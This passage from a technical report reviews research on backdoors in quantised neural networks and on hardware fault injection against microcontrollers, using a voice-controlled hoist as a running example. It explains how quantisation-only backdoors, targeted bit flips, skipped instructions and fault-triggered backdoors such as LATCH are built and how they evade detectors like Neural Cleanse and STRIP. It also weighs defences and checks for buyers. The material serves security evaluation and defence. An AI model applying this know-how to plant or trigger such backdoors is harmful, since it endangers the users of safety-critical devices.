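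The conversion method supports this explanation. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's "dynamic" quantisation, which by default converts fully connected layers but not convolutions. A ResNet-18 is almost entirely convolutions, with one fully connected layer at the end. If they kept the default, more than 99% of the weights stayed in floating point, which would explain why accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point. The one quantised layer would still be enough to block the gradients. Their 4-bit models, simulated with floating-point numbers, did provide gradients, and Neural Cleanse found one of the two backdoors in those models.

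Other experiments also suggest that detectors can work on quantised models. Neural Cleanse gave an index above 2 for four of the nine int8 models of Ma and colleagues, although the four named in their text differ from the four in their table. It also missed some of their backdoored float models, so quantisation can't explain all of its misses. STRIP clearly separated triggered images from clean ones on their int8 models. Neural Cleanse flagged seven of nine models with QuRA backdoors, until the attackers redesigned the triggers to avoid it. In the work on small 8-bit networks described earlier, Hommes and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to find both of their one-pixel backdoors.

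*Quantization Blindspots* is good evidence that a buyer can't simply run Neural Cleanse on an int8 file and trust a clean result. Its evidence that detectors generally miss backdoors in int8 models is weak, because Pandey and Ye tested one simple attack on one network design and reported no false-alarm rates for clean models.

They advise buyers to run detectors on the float model before quantising it. This makes sense for an ordinary backdoor, but it would miss the two-step attack on TensorFlow Lite, which leaves nothing active in the float model. A buyer who has both versions should check both. Checking the int8 version means rebuilding the network so that floating-point numbers imitate its integer arithmetic. Ma and colleagues built such an emulator to speed up their attack, cutting one pass through the training data from an estimated 83 hours to about 2 minutes. They warn that building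 one takes detailed knowledge of the converter, which many buyers lack.

### Most of the tested networks are too big

Most of these experiments use ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. At one byte each, the weights would take up 11 MB, more than five times the NUCLEO board's 2 MB of storage and about 200 times the size of the keyword spotter. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are larger still. Even the standard MobileNetV2, with 3.5 million weights, wouldn't fit on the board.

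Ma and colleagues expect larger networks to be more vulnerable, presumably because an attacker has more weights to adjust. A keyword spotter has far fewer, and its normal job depends more on each one. But the neuron in the hoist example needed only 100 weights, and the spotter has 38,600. The two-step attack also starts from an ordinary backdoor, which small networks can learn. It would probably work on some TinyML models, but we can't infer how often from the success rates on these large networks.

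### Rounding in a different way

Changing the rounding rule is a natural defence, because the two-step attack depends on the attacker knowing what value each weight will be rounded to. In the hoist example, every weight is 0.1251. Rounding up to 0.13 gives an error of 0.0049, and rounding down to 0.12 gives 0.0051. Rounding down therefore adds only 0.0002 to the error on each weight, but it lowers the sum from 13 to 12, and the neuron no longer responds to the tone.

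EFRAP, a 2024 defence that Pandey and Ye recommend as a starting point, targets these backdoors by departing from nearest rounding. Chen, Zhang and colleagues say that even small changes to the quantisation method can weaken or disable the attacks. Changing the step size may also be enough. With S = 0.0101 instead of 0.01, a weight of 0.1251 becomes 12.39 steps and rounds to 12 instead of 13.

An attacker could prepare for this by keeping the weights further from the midpoint. With all 100 weights at 0.1265, the float sum is 12.65, still below the threshold, and ordinary rounding still gives 13. Rounding a weight down creates an error of 0.0065, compared with 0.0035 for rounding up, so a defence that reverses the rounding of many such weights is more likely to hurt accuracy.

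Ma and colleagues propose adding a little random noise to the float weights before conversion. A weight of 0.1251, for example, rounds the other way if it falls by just over 0.0001. In tests on two photo networks, small amounts of noise changed most of the affected integers by no more than 1 and sharply reduced the attack success rate, with little effect on clean accuracy. With more noise, the attack success rate rose again, apparently because the noise undid the retraining that hid the backdoor in the float model. Even more noise damaged both the backdoor and the model's normal performance.

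This makes the right amount of noise hard to choose. The researchers could measure the attack success rate because they knew the trigger, but the hoist maker can measure only clean accuracy, which stays high even at the noise level where the backdoor returns. It could instead retrain the float model briefly on its own recordings before quantising it. This would also move many weights across a rounding boundary, but the effect on the backdoor would be just as hard to measure.

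None of this helps if the attacker controls the converter, as in QuRA. The buyer then has to do the rounding with a tool it trusts.

### Comparing the float and int8 models

A buyer who has both the original and the converted model can run the same recordings through each and compare their answers. Converting a clean model usually changes a few answers too, mostly where two words have nearly equal scores. In Ma and colleagues' ResNet18 photo test, accuracy fell by 0.46 points when they converted the backdoored model and by 0.05 points when they converted a clean one. On the hoist maker's 1,000 recordings, a drop of half a point would mean five extra mistakes, too few to raise suspicion.

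Comparing the original and converted models on clean recordings may not reveal a backdoor. In the hoist example, the neuron stays off in both models unless the tone plays, so even comparing their exact scores would show only ordinary rounding errors. In the compiler attack, the original and compiled models agreed on every clean test image. Texas Instruments advises checking that the board and the PC give the same answer, but with clean inputs that check would miss both backdoors.

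A better comparison would search for inputs on which the two models disagree. With an emulator for the int8 model, the buyer could adapt Neural Cleanse to look for one small sound that changes the int8 model's answer on most recordings without changing the float model's. A few disagreements would be weak evidence of a backdoor, since Chen, Peng and colleagues found near-ties of this kind in 31 popular models. A single sound that makes the models disagree on hundreds of recordings would be much harder to explain as ordinary rounding. This suggestion is based on how the attacks work, and the search could still miss a trigger that depends on the speaker or the word.

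A buyer with only a compiled library has no float model to compare it with. If the supplier offers a laboratory's report that the model is free of backdoors, the buyer should ask which version the laboratory tested, because a report on the float model doesn't cover the int8 code on the chip.

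## Laboratory fault injection on microcontrollers

Even a laboratory that tests the exact int8 code used in the hoist tests it on an undisturbed chip. A flash of light, a magnetic pulse or a dip in the power supply can make a microcontroller compute wrongly without changing the model file. Researchers have used such faults since the 1990s to extract secret keys from encryption chips, and in 2018 they began trying them on microcontrollers that run neural networks.

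### Light, magnetism and voltage

To inject a fault with a laser, an attacker first has to open the chip's package and expose the silicon. The laser's light creates a small current in the transistors under the beam, and that current can change the value of a bit. No other common method can target a single bit as reliably.

An electromagnetic pulse gets through the package. The attacker sends a short burst of current through a small coil above the chip, and the changing magnetic field induces a voltage in the chip's wiring. Faraday's law gives its size:

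voltage = −dΦ/dt

An electromagnetic pulse induces a voltage in loops of the chip's wiring, and the faster the field changes, the larger the voltage. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) write in *The Weight of a Bit* that this voltage can flip bits in memory or disrupt signals crossing the chip. The pulse affects a wider area than a laser spot, so its results are harder to repeat exactly.

A voltage glitch briefly changes the chip's supply voltage. A clock glitch adds an early clock tick, so the processor starts its next step before finishing the last one. Both are cheap, but they affect the whole chip, and the attacker has to reach its power or clock connections.

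Any of these disturbances can garble an instruction so that the program continues as if the processor had skipped it. They can also corrupt an activation (one of the numbers passed from layer to layer) or change a weight, either in memory or on its way to the processor.

### Passing and lasting faults

How long a fault lasts depends on where the chip stores the affected value. *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) explains that a typical 32-bit microcontroller stores the weights in flash, which keeps its contents without power, and does its calculations in SRAM, working memory that loses its contents when the power is off. Each new recording overwrites the activations in SRAM, so a flipped bit there usually spoils only one answer.

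A fault in flash can also be temporary. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) describes a laser experiment on the flash of a chip with an Arm Cortex-M3, a common 32-bit processor. Firing the laser while the processor was reading a word made a chosen bit read as 1 instead of 0. The stored data didn't change, so the next read without the laser was correct.

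Faults in weights held in working memory can persist until the device reloads them, which may not happen for weeks. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) fired single electromagnetic pulses at a USB stick that runs networks for a host computer. At the most sensitive spots, 18% to 31% of the pulses left an image network less than 5% accurate until the host reloaded the model. Pulses did the same damage at similar rates when the stick was idle with its model already loaded, so a check that runs only at loading would miss it.

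The stick is far more powerful than a microcontroller, and it holds the loaded model in its own memory. A keyword spotter that reads its weights directly from flash doesn't have this weakness. But some programs might copy the weights to SRAM for speed, and the 52.5 KB model would fit easily in the NUCLEO board's 640 KB.

Changes to the flash cells themselves survive a restart. An attacker would normally make them by writing new data through a debugging port. Huckelberry and colleagues describe this as much simpler than fault injection if the manufacturer has left the port open.

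### Why Rowhammer doesn't carry over

Many papers on bit flips in neural networks rely on Rowhammer, an attack on DRAM, the main memory of PCs and phones. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it regularly. A program that repeatedly accesses the same row of capacitors can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows enough to flip some bits before the next refresh. The attacker only has to run a program on the machine, without a laser or coil.

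SRAM holds each bit in a small loop of transistors that keeps pushing the value back to 0 or 1. Flash traps charge on an insulated part of a transistor, where it can stay for years. Neither has the leaky capacitors that Rowhammer exploits. Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) say in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* that Rowhammer works only on DRAM, and therefore not on microcontrollers.

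Huckelberry and colleagues list flipped weights in DRAM among the dangers for TinyML, but that danger doesn't apply to a keyword spotter whose weights are stored in flash. Some boards add a separate DRAM chip for camera images or larger models, and their makers would have to consider Rowhammer. To flip a bit in the hoist's model without rewriting the storage, an attacker must be close enough to disturb the chip.

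### One flipped bit in an integer and in a float

The damage from a flipped bit depends on the number format. In an int8 weight, the top bit counts as −128, and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The integer 12 is 00001100. If the top bit flips, the byte becomes 10001100, which is −128 + 12 = −116. With a step size S of 0.01 and a zero-point of 0, the weight goes from 0.12 to −1.16. If the lowest bit flips instead, the weight goes to only 0.13.

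A single bit flip changes an int8 weight by at most 128 steps, or 1.28 in this layer, but that can be enough to keep a neuron from switching on. The neuron in the earlier rounding example added up 100 weights of 0.13 and switched on when the sum exceeded 12.75. Flipping the top bit of one weight lowers the sum from 13 to 11.72, so the neuron stays off.

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent e and 23 for a fraction m:

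value = ±2^(e − 127) × 1.m

A weight of 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the top bit flips, the exponent becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. A sum that includes this weight is far larger than everything else in the layer. If a fault sets all eight exponent bits to 1, the weight becomes infinite or "not a number" (NaN), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN.

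In most networks, nearly all weights are smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0. Dumont and colleagues' 2021 overview describes a simulation in which flipping this bit in one random weight ruined a large image network. Converting a model to int8 removes this danger.

### Choosing which bits to flip

Random bit flips in an int8 network usually do little harm, so an attacker has to choose which bits to flip. The Bit-Flip Attack, which Rakin, He and Fan published in 2019, uses a few sample inputs to estimate how much each bit affects the loss. It then flips the bits with the largest estimated effect one at a time, measuring the loss and undoing each flip before trying the next. It keeps the flip that raised the loss most and repeats the search on the altered network.

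In 2021, Dumont and colleagues reported a simulation in which 13 bit flips reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%. The network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, so 0.1% is no better than guessing. Its weights take up about 93 million bits, so a fault in a random bit would have only a 1 in 7 million chance of hitting one of those 13. The attacker must also know all the weights and be able to flip any bit without changing its neighbours.

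The 2023 laser experiment by Dumont and colleagues is the closest physical test of this idea on a microcontroller. They used a Cortex-M3 chip and a 620-weight network for handwritten digits. Their laser could change a bit from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0. This limits the attack, because the top bit of an int8 weight is 1 when the weight is negative. Setting that bit can turn 12 into −116, but the laser can't clear it to make a negative weight positive.

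The researchers adapted the search to this restriction and fired the laser only when the chip read the weights the search had selected. Changing five bits, about 0.1% of the total, cut accuracy from 92% to 39%. Changing ten cut it to 25%, and more faults did not reduce it further. The measurements came from 100 test images, so each figure could be off by up to about 10 points, but the results closely matched the simulation.

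The network was small, about a sixtieth the size of the keyword spotter. Dumont and colleagues expect the method to work on larger models. They see the chip as the main obstacle, because the attacker has to work out how its flash arranges the bits. The attacker also has to keep the laser on the opened chip and fire again for every word, because the laser doesn't change the stored weights. This is realistic on a test bench but hardly possible on a working hoist.

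### Skipped instructions

The first physical experiment left the weights alone. Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepLaser*, used a laser on an ATmega328P, the 8-bit chip of the Arduino Uno board, while it computed activation functions. These are the formulas that turn a neuron's sum into its output. One of them is the sigmoid:

sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The laser made the chip skip the instruction that negates x in the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The chip therefore computed 1 / (1 + e^x), which equals 1 − sigmoid(x), so a neuron that should have output 0.9 output 0.1. A similar skip reversed the sign of the tanh function's output. With ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with 0, the skip made the output always 0.

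The chip ran only a tiny network with random weights. To estimate the effect on a useful network, the researchers simulated the same faults in networks that read digits. To succeed more than 50% of the time, an attacker had to fault at least half the neurons in the last hidden layer, or three-quarters of them with ReLU. Causing a single wrong answer would therefore take many well-timed laser shots.

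Gaine and colleagues found places where one skipped instruction does much more harm. They used a chip with a Cortex-M4, the type of processor in the NUCLEO board and the STM32F303RC. The chip ran an int8 network with 70,914 parameters, nearly twice as many as the keyword spotter. The network sorts pictures of clothes into ten classes, and without faults it classified 77 of the 100 test pictures correctly.

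A neuron adds a constant, its bias, to the sum of its weighted inputs. A fault while the chip was storing a bias left a wrong value, often one far too large. One such fault cut accuracy to between 26% and 41% with the laser, depending on the neuron, and to between 35% and 56% with an electromagnetic pulse. When the fault hit the first neuron, the network classified about half the pictures as "T-shirt". Faults in ReLU did less damage, leaving accuracy at 74% with the laser and 61% with the pulse.

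Gaine and colleagues also attacked the loop that applies the 32 filters of the first layer. Skipping one instruction ends the loop early. When this happened after the 17th filter, accuracy barely changed, probably because the network had more filters than it needed. When it happened at the start, the previous picture's results stayed in memory and the network repeated its previous answer. If the hoist's operator said "go" and then "stop", the network could output "go" both times. Gaine and colleagues call this a memory effect, and it leaves no trace once the next word overwrites the memory.

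Clock glitches can produce skips too. Hommes and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Fukuda and colleagues glitched an 8-bit microcontroller during softmax, the step that turns the final scores into probabilities. Softmax goes through the classes in a loop. The glitch ended the loop after the first class, and every input got that class as its answer. In 2025 Lee and colleagues did the same on an STM32F303, the family that includes the STM32F303RC. (The 2018 laser attack had produced only invalid output from softmax.)

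The attacker in these experiments can't freely choose the answer. If "go" is the first class in the hoist's list, the glitch turns "stop" into "go", but if "silence" is first, the hoist ignores the command. *Precision Strike* (Malik, Aydin and Aysu, 2025) reports a targeted misclassification with a single clock glitch, but on an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the designer can rearrange. The FPGA ran the network as dedicated hardware rather than as a program, so the result may not apply to a microcontroller.

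### Pulses aimed at memory and accelerators

Some of the larger figures in this field come from hardware only loosely related to microcontrollers. Bhasin and Picek aimed electromagnetic pulses at the same Intel stick that Kučerák and colleagues later tested. Hommes and colleagues report that 21% of the injections succeeded and that the wrong answers were repeatable. That figure does not measure lost accuracy, and it comes from a device with many processors working in parallel.

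Goswami and colleagues (2025) used pulses to corrupt int8 weights in non-volatile memory, and accuracy fell by up to 40%. Small networks were affected more than large ones, which would be a concern for TinyML, but the networks tested were versions of MobileNet, ResNet and EfficientNet, which are usually much larger than a keyword spotter. Later descriptions of the hardware also differ. Breier and colleagues (2026) describe it as a TinyML platform with FRAM, a memory that keeps its contents without power, while Hommes and colleagues list it as an FPGA board.

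In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier and colleagues compared four number formats under the same pulse. They loaded up to 4 MB of a network's weights into a separate SRAM chip, fired one pulse at it, read the weights back and ran the damaged network on a graphics card. The networks were large and sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The pulse changed about 6% to 7.5% of the bits in every format, so the differences in accuracy come from the formats.

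| Network and format | No fault | Fault in first layers | Fault in middle | Fault in last layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11, 32-bit float | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |

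The float networks failed in almost every case. About 1.3% of the 32-bit weights in a damaged segment became NaN, and others grew to around 10^38, neither of which can happen with integer weights.

Int8 VGG-11 kept an accuracy of around 70% only when the pulse hit the middle of the network, a condition the paper's summary leaves out. One layer there takes up about 98 MB, and a single pulse changed roughly 0.6% of its weights. When the pulse hit the first layers, the int8 model's accuracy was no better than guessing.

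The whole keyword spotter would fill just over 1% of that 4 MB chip, so a pulse of this kind could damage every layer at once, including the first. The model also has no 98 MB layer to absorb the errors, so the good result for VGG-11 probably doesn't apply to it. It is hard to predict how badly the keyword spotter would do, because a microcontroller's built-in flash may respond to a pulse differently from a separate SRAM chip. Breier and colleagues leave a test on a microcontroller for future work.

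### Does it take a state to do this?

A university or a small company could afford equipment for fault injection. In 2023, Gaine and colleagues put the cost of their laser bench at about €100,000 and their electromagnetic bench at about €30,000. The two electromagnetic studies from 2026 used a commercial pulse generator and moved the coil with parts from hobby 3D printers. Hommes and colleagues used pulses and voltage glitches on a Cortex-M4 and call both methods inexpensive. The claim by Huckelberry and colleagues in 2024 that fault attacks require "nation-state level tooling" therefore looks too strong. They also wrote that the attacks are often costly, can break the device, and require very detailed knowledge of it.

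The claim about knowledge is better supported. Gaine and colleagues had the source code, and their test program sent a signal that triggered the equipment. Their electromagnetic pulses caused useful faults in only about one eight-hundredth of the chip's surface, and the search for that area caused many freezes and restarts. Someone who bought a finished hoist would have no such signal and perhaps no code. They could practise on a second hoist with the same chip, but this would take time and skill.

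Attackers would have easier options than fault injection, such as playing a recording of "go" or, if the debugging port is open, replacing the model. Fault injection makes more sense against a device whose storage is locked (for instance by secure boot) and whose output is valuable to an attacker, such as a door lock that recognises its owner's voice. It also matters to a buyer whose supplier has planted a backdoor that only a fault can trigger.

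### Protection in the chip and in the program

Huckelberry and colleagues think developers can do little against these attacks except choose a robust microcontroller. One useful feature is error-correcting memory, which stores a few extra check bits with each word of data. When the processor reads the word, the memory recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. STMicroelectronics sells chips that can correct one wrong bit and detect two.

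Error correction would probably fix the faults from a laser that changes one bit per word. It would be less effective against a pulse like the one in *The Weight of a Bit*. If 7.5% of the bits are wrong, a 32-bit word has an average of 2.4 wrong bits, and in that experiment the errors came in long runs. Error correction can miss three or more errors in a word, or make a false correction. It also doesn't help when the processor skips an instruction, because the data in memory is still correct.

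A program can add its own error-correcting codes on a chip that lacks them, but they take extra time and storage. *Dependability analysis of neural networks implemented in Arduino* (2026) compares several such codes for a compressed network under injected faults. Breier and colleagues describe RADAR, a method with less overhead, which stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights and verifies the checksums while the network is in use. For ResNet-18, it detected 96.1% of attacks, with about 1% more computation and 5.6 KB of extra memory. With groups of the same size, the keyword spotter would need about 20 bytes.

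A checksum can miss a temporary fault. If a laser changes a weight only while the network is reading it, a checksum computed a moment later may use the correct value. In 2023, Dumont and colleagues knew of no defence against weight attacks that anyone had tested with real injected faults.

Redundancy means doing the same work more than once. The hoist could classify each recording twice and act only if the answers agree. This would catch most brief faults, but it doubles the computing time and energy, and a lasting fault would give the same wrong answer both times. Repeating only the critical instructions takes less time and energy. Such schemes often assume that a fault can skip just one instruction, but *Experimental Analysis of the Electromagnetic Instruction Skip Fault Model* reports skips of several in a row, and *Experimental Analysis of the Laser-Induced Instruction Skip Fault Model*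 reports that a laser can skip any number.

Voltage monitors can reset the chip when the power supply leaves its safe range, and clock monitors do the same for the clock. Both are suited to inexpensive glitching attacks, but they may not react to a laser or a small coil, which disturbs one part of the chip and can leave the main supply almost unchanged. A metal shield helps against coils, but an attacker can remove it.

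Some repairs add almost no overhead. Gaine and colleagues recommend clearing the working memory between inputs, which prevents the memory effect. In simulation, they also restored the original accuracy by resetting any bias outside a fixed range. The supplier or integrator has to build in these measures, because a buyer with a compiled library can't change the code.

The buyer can still run a reference input with a known answer from time to time, which is one of the checks that Kučerák and colleagues suggest. The hoist could store a recording of "stop" and run the model on it before each shift. One second of sound, at 16,000 samples per second and one byte per sample, takes 16 KB, which fits on most of these boards. The test would reveal severe lasting damage to the weights, but not a fault that comes and goes between tests.

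### What the hoist maker would see

Suppose an operator says "stop", and a fault causes the hoist to classify the command as "go". The hoist maker reads the model back from flash and finds that it matches the delivered file byte for byte. An engineer then plays the saved recording to the same hoist and gets "stop". With the tone backdoor described earlier, the same recording would have produced "go" every time, on every hoist with that model.

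If the fault has damaged weights in working memory, the hoist keeps making mistakes until someone restarts it, while the hoist next to it works normally. If the fault has changed the flash, the mistakes continue after a restart and the stored file no longer matches the original. The acceptance test can't reveal either problem because it took place before the fault.

The engineer should therefore record which hoist failed, where it stood and what else was running. The engineer should also look for unexplained restarts around the same time, since badly aimed pulses often crash the chip. These signs don't prove an attack, because a motor that draws a heavy current can also pull down the supply voltage and cause the same kinds of error. If a hoist misrecognizes commands only when its own motor starts, it probably has a poor power supply.

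## Experiments in which hardware faults plant or trigger a backdoor

An attacker who injects a fault into a clean model can rarely choose which wrong answer results, but a backdoor makes that choice possible. Researchers have used faults to plant backdoors during training and in finished models, and in 2026 a team built a backdoor whose trigger is a fault.

### Faults during training

*FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) describes how to plant a backdoor without changing any training example or label. The attacker causes a fault while the network is training, but only on examples of one target class. The fault is the same as in the laser experiment on the Arduino chip, where a skipped instruction made ReLU output 0 for every sum instead of only for negative ones.

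Suppose the target is "go". On half of the "go" recordings, the attacker forces 25 neurons in the first layer to 0. The later layers learn that "go" is the right answer when those 25 neurons are silent. After training, the attacker needs no more faults, only an input that keeps the same neurons silent. For each of them, the input must satisfy

x · wⱼ + bⱼ ≤ 0

Here x is the input, and wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and bias of neuron j. Standard software can solve a set of such inequalities in seconds. The attacker has to know the weights of the 25 neurons but not the rest of the network.

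The main test network, which read handwritten digits, had about 111,000 parameters. This was roughly three times as many as the keyword spotter had, but few enough that an int8 version would fit on the STM32F303RC. The researchers trained 100 backdoored versions with different target digits and numbers of faulted neurons. These versions were 96.9% to 98% accurate, compared with about 97.3% for a clean network. Across the paper's experiments, the attack succeeded 60% to 100% of the time with as few as 25 neurons faulted. The attack images were mostly everyday icons with visible noise, which a person would not mistake for digits.

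Solving inequalities becomes impractical for large networks. In *DeepBaR*, Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues (2024) instead started from an ordinary photograph and gradually adjusted it, pushing the faulted neurons towards 0 while keeping the picture close to the original. They continued training three large image networks and faulted a whole layer on 90% of the target class's images.

| Network | Passes through the training data | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
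| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 1 | 72.4% | 72.3% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 76.1% | 74.5% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 76.1% | 75.2% | 97.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 | 74.4% | 73.5% | 3.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | 74.4% | 74.5% | 88.9% |

(The success rates are for faults in a late layer. In an early layer they never exceeded 14%.)

DenseNet-121 never gave the target answer with more than 10% confidence, so a device that discards low-confidence answers would have rejected every attack on it. The other success rates probably overstate what the faults contribute, because Martínez-Mejía and colleagues count an attack as successful even if the same picture would also fool a clean network. They also cite an older method that alters only the pictures and succeeds more than 99% of the time on the same three designs. The backdoor's advantage is that the attacker can make the pictures faster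 and with less visible noise.

Both teams simulated the faults in software. The digit collection has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so faulting 25 neurons on half the images of one digit would take about 75,000 faults in every pass through the data. The attacker would also have to know which image the computer was processing, and training computers usually process many at once. A dishonest supplier could get the same effect by changing the training code, so the attack makes more sense for an outsider who wants to corrupt an honest supplier's model.

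The hoist maker could therefore listen to every training recording, find nothing wrong and still receive a backdoored model. Retraining may help. When Martínez-Mejía and colleagues retrained a backdoored VGG-19 with 1,000 correctly labelled attack pictures, the attack success rate fell to about 5%. But they knew which layer to target when they made those pictures, which a buyer wouldn't know.

### Bit flips that add a backdoor to a finished model

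An attacker who can't interfere with the training can change the weights afterwards. In *TBT* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan used bit flips to plant a backdoor in a deployed model. The flips strengthen the connections from certain neurons to the target answer, and the trigger is designed to activate those neurons. Roy, Wang and colleagues report in *ROBBIN* (2026) that this attack needed 84 flips for a ResNet-20 trained on the ten-class photo set. ProFlip (2021) needed 12, and OneFlip (2025) needs one.

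The floating-point format helps explain why one flip can be enough. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer stays near 0 on ordinary recordings, and its connection to "go" has a weight of 0.1. Flipping one exponent bit multiplies the weight by 16, to 1.6. The model's answers to ordinary recordings barely change, because the neuron is still near 0. But a trigger that activates the neuron now pushes the model strongly towards "go". In an int8 model with a step size of 0.01, one flip could raise the same weight to 0.74 at most. An int8 model can therefore still be attacked this way, but it may need more flips.

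These small numbers are for an attacker who can flip exactly the chosen bits and no others. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) says that earlier software simulations were often unrealistic and reports the first complete attack of this kind on real hardware.

Roy and colleagues later ran OneFlip on three ordinary computer memory modules and found that Rowhammer also flipped other bits. The attack worked well on the module with the fewest vulnerable cells. On the module with the most, it succeeded 66.7% of the time, and the ResNet-20's clean accuracy fell from 90.2% to 64.2%. Roy and colleagues were comparing OneFlip with their own rival attack and gave both the same trigger size and position, so OneFlip might do better with its original settings.

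The attack first maps the vulnerable memory cells, then places the weights so that even accidental flips help the backdoor. It succeeded about 90% of the time on all three modules and kept clean accuracy above 83%. But the trigger was a patch covering about a tenth of the image, and it worked 49% to 62% of the time on the undamaged ResNet-20. The bit flips therefore added less than half of the reported success rate for that network.

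These attacks assume that the model's weights are in DRAM, but the keyword spotter's weights are in flash. Someone who can rewrite the flash can install a completely different model, so they don't need to keep the number of bit flips small.

### A backdoor that only a fault can trigger

Hommes and colleagues used a hardware fault as the trigger in an attack they call LATCH. The attacker first studies a copy of the target chip to find a fault that reliably changes one internal number in the same way, then builds a backdoor that this change activates. In the main tests, the fault set one byte of a layer's output to 127, the largest int8 value.

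To train the backdoor, the researchers labelled 10% of the training examples "7" and replaced that byte with 127 as each of those images passed through the network, leaving the images themselves unchanged. The network learned to answer "7" whenever the byte was 127, a value that ordinary images don't normally produce. A supplier could do the same to the hoist's keyword spotter with "go" as the target.

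An intermediary without training data could edit the int8 weights instead. In the digit reader, Hommes and colleagues set up a chain of very strong connections from the chosen byte to the answer "7". The edited model was 97.4% accurate on clean images, and the attack success rate was 99.2%. The edit leaves traces that an engineer looking through the weights might notice, such as groups of weights that are all 0 except for one at the maximum. A backdoor trained in the usual way should leave no such obvious pattern.

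The researchers aimed electromagnetic pulses at the NUCLEO-L4R5ZI board and applied voltage glitches to a separate Cortex-M4 board designed for such experiments. The networks classified either handwritten digits or the ten-class photos. For comparison, the table includes the one-pixel backdoors described earlier.

| Task and location of trigger | Clean accuracy | Pulses that caused the right fault | Voltage glitches that caused the right fault | Detectors that found the backdoor (of 4) |
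| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, input pixel | 99.3% | 34.3% | 32.2% | 4 |
| Digits, first layer | 99.4% | 20.2% | 99.9% | 3 |
| Digits, second layer | 99.4% | 17.8% | 100% | 1 |
| Photos, input pixel | 80.0% | – | – | 3 |
| Photos, first layer | 83.7% | – | – | 1 |
| Photos, second layer | 84.4% | 5.8% | 100% | 0 |

Hommes and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate, counting only the faults that worked. In all of those cases, the model gave the attacker's answer. An attacker using pulses against the photo network would need about 17 attempts on average, and some failed attempts restart the chip. When the researchers aimed at a single multiplication instruction in the digit reader, 13% of the pulses worked, and the first success took a median of six tries.

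The same fault has no noticeable effect on a clean model, because one wrong byte disturbs it too little. The backdoor also does nothing without the fault, so testing only the model or only the chip would find no problem.

### Why detectors miss it

Neural Cleanse and STRIP look for triggers in the input, which this attack never changes. A third detector, ABS, raises the values of neurons to test whether any of them controls the answer. It found only the pixel and first-layer backdoors in the digit reader, although it seems well suited to this attack. Hommes and colleagues explain that ABS, too, depends on finding an input pattern. Activation clustering was the only detector to find the second-layer backdoor in the digit reader, but it missed both internal backdoors in the photo network.

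The researchers then adapted STRIP by injecting the known fault during each check. This version detected the backdoor almost perfectly but wrongly rejected nearly every clean input, because the injected fault forces the same answer whatever the input. It is useless as a filter in a working product, but it could be a good way to test a purchased model. With the same byte changed, a clean model would still give different answers to different recordings, while a backdoored one would answer "go" almost every time.

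The buyer doesn't know which byte to change, but an engineer with the weights could try them all on a PC. Suppose the keyword spotter passes 70,000 numbers between its layers. Testing each one at its highest and lowest values on 20 recordings would take 2.8 million runs, or about 47 minutes at 1,000 runs a second. This search is an inference from how LATCH works, and it would miss a backdoor that needs several bytes to change at once. A buyer with a compiled library would have to reverse-engineer it first, because it doesn't let the buyer set internal values.

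### What the attacker has to control

Before the sale, a supplier or intermediary has to alter the model to suit a particular fault. Which byte the fault changes depends on the chip and on how the program carries out the calculation, so the attacker has to know both. After the sale, someone has to bring equipment to the device and disturb the right step of the calculation. Hommes and colleagues added a signal to their test program to mark that step. They acknowledge that the attack is harder without the signal, and suggest that an attacker could work out the timing by measuring the device as it runs.

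A supplier who wanted to misdirect a hoist could more easily use a faint tone as the trigger. LATCH makes more sense against a device that an accomplice has a reason to visit and that the buyer will test thoroughly, such as a voice-controlled lock, because none of the recordings the buyer plays will contain the trigger.

A buyer with an open project might stop the fault from working by retraining the network or compiling it with a different library, because the same pulse could then change a different byte. Hommes and colleagues didn't test this, and an attacker with enough time might find another fault that works.

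The researchers tested a software defence that reads each input value twice, adds and subtracts a different random number each time, and compares the results. The program detected a fault after 21.4% of the 500 pulses aimed at the protected code, and no pulse caused the intended change undetected. Two well-timed faults could still defeat it. A similar defence for the main multiplication instruction uses ten instructions instead of one, which would make the network much slower.

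Running the whole network twice, as suggested earlier for brief faults, would cost less. An attacker whose pulses work 17.8% of the time would hit both runs about 3% of the time. The voltage glitches worked on almost every attempt, so an attacker who could time two of them would probably get "go" from both runs.

### Malicious circuits

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit made by someone in its supply chain, so it can be present even when the model supplier is honest and the model file is clean. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) considers a chip built to run one particular network. The attacker can see the design and the weights, but not the training or test data. The attacker picks an input as the trigger and works out what values it produces inside the network. A small added circuit detects those values and changes the output of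 a few neurons.

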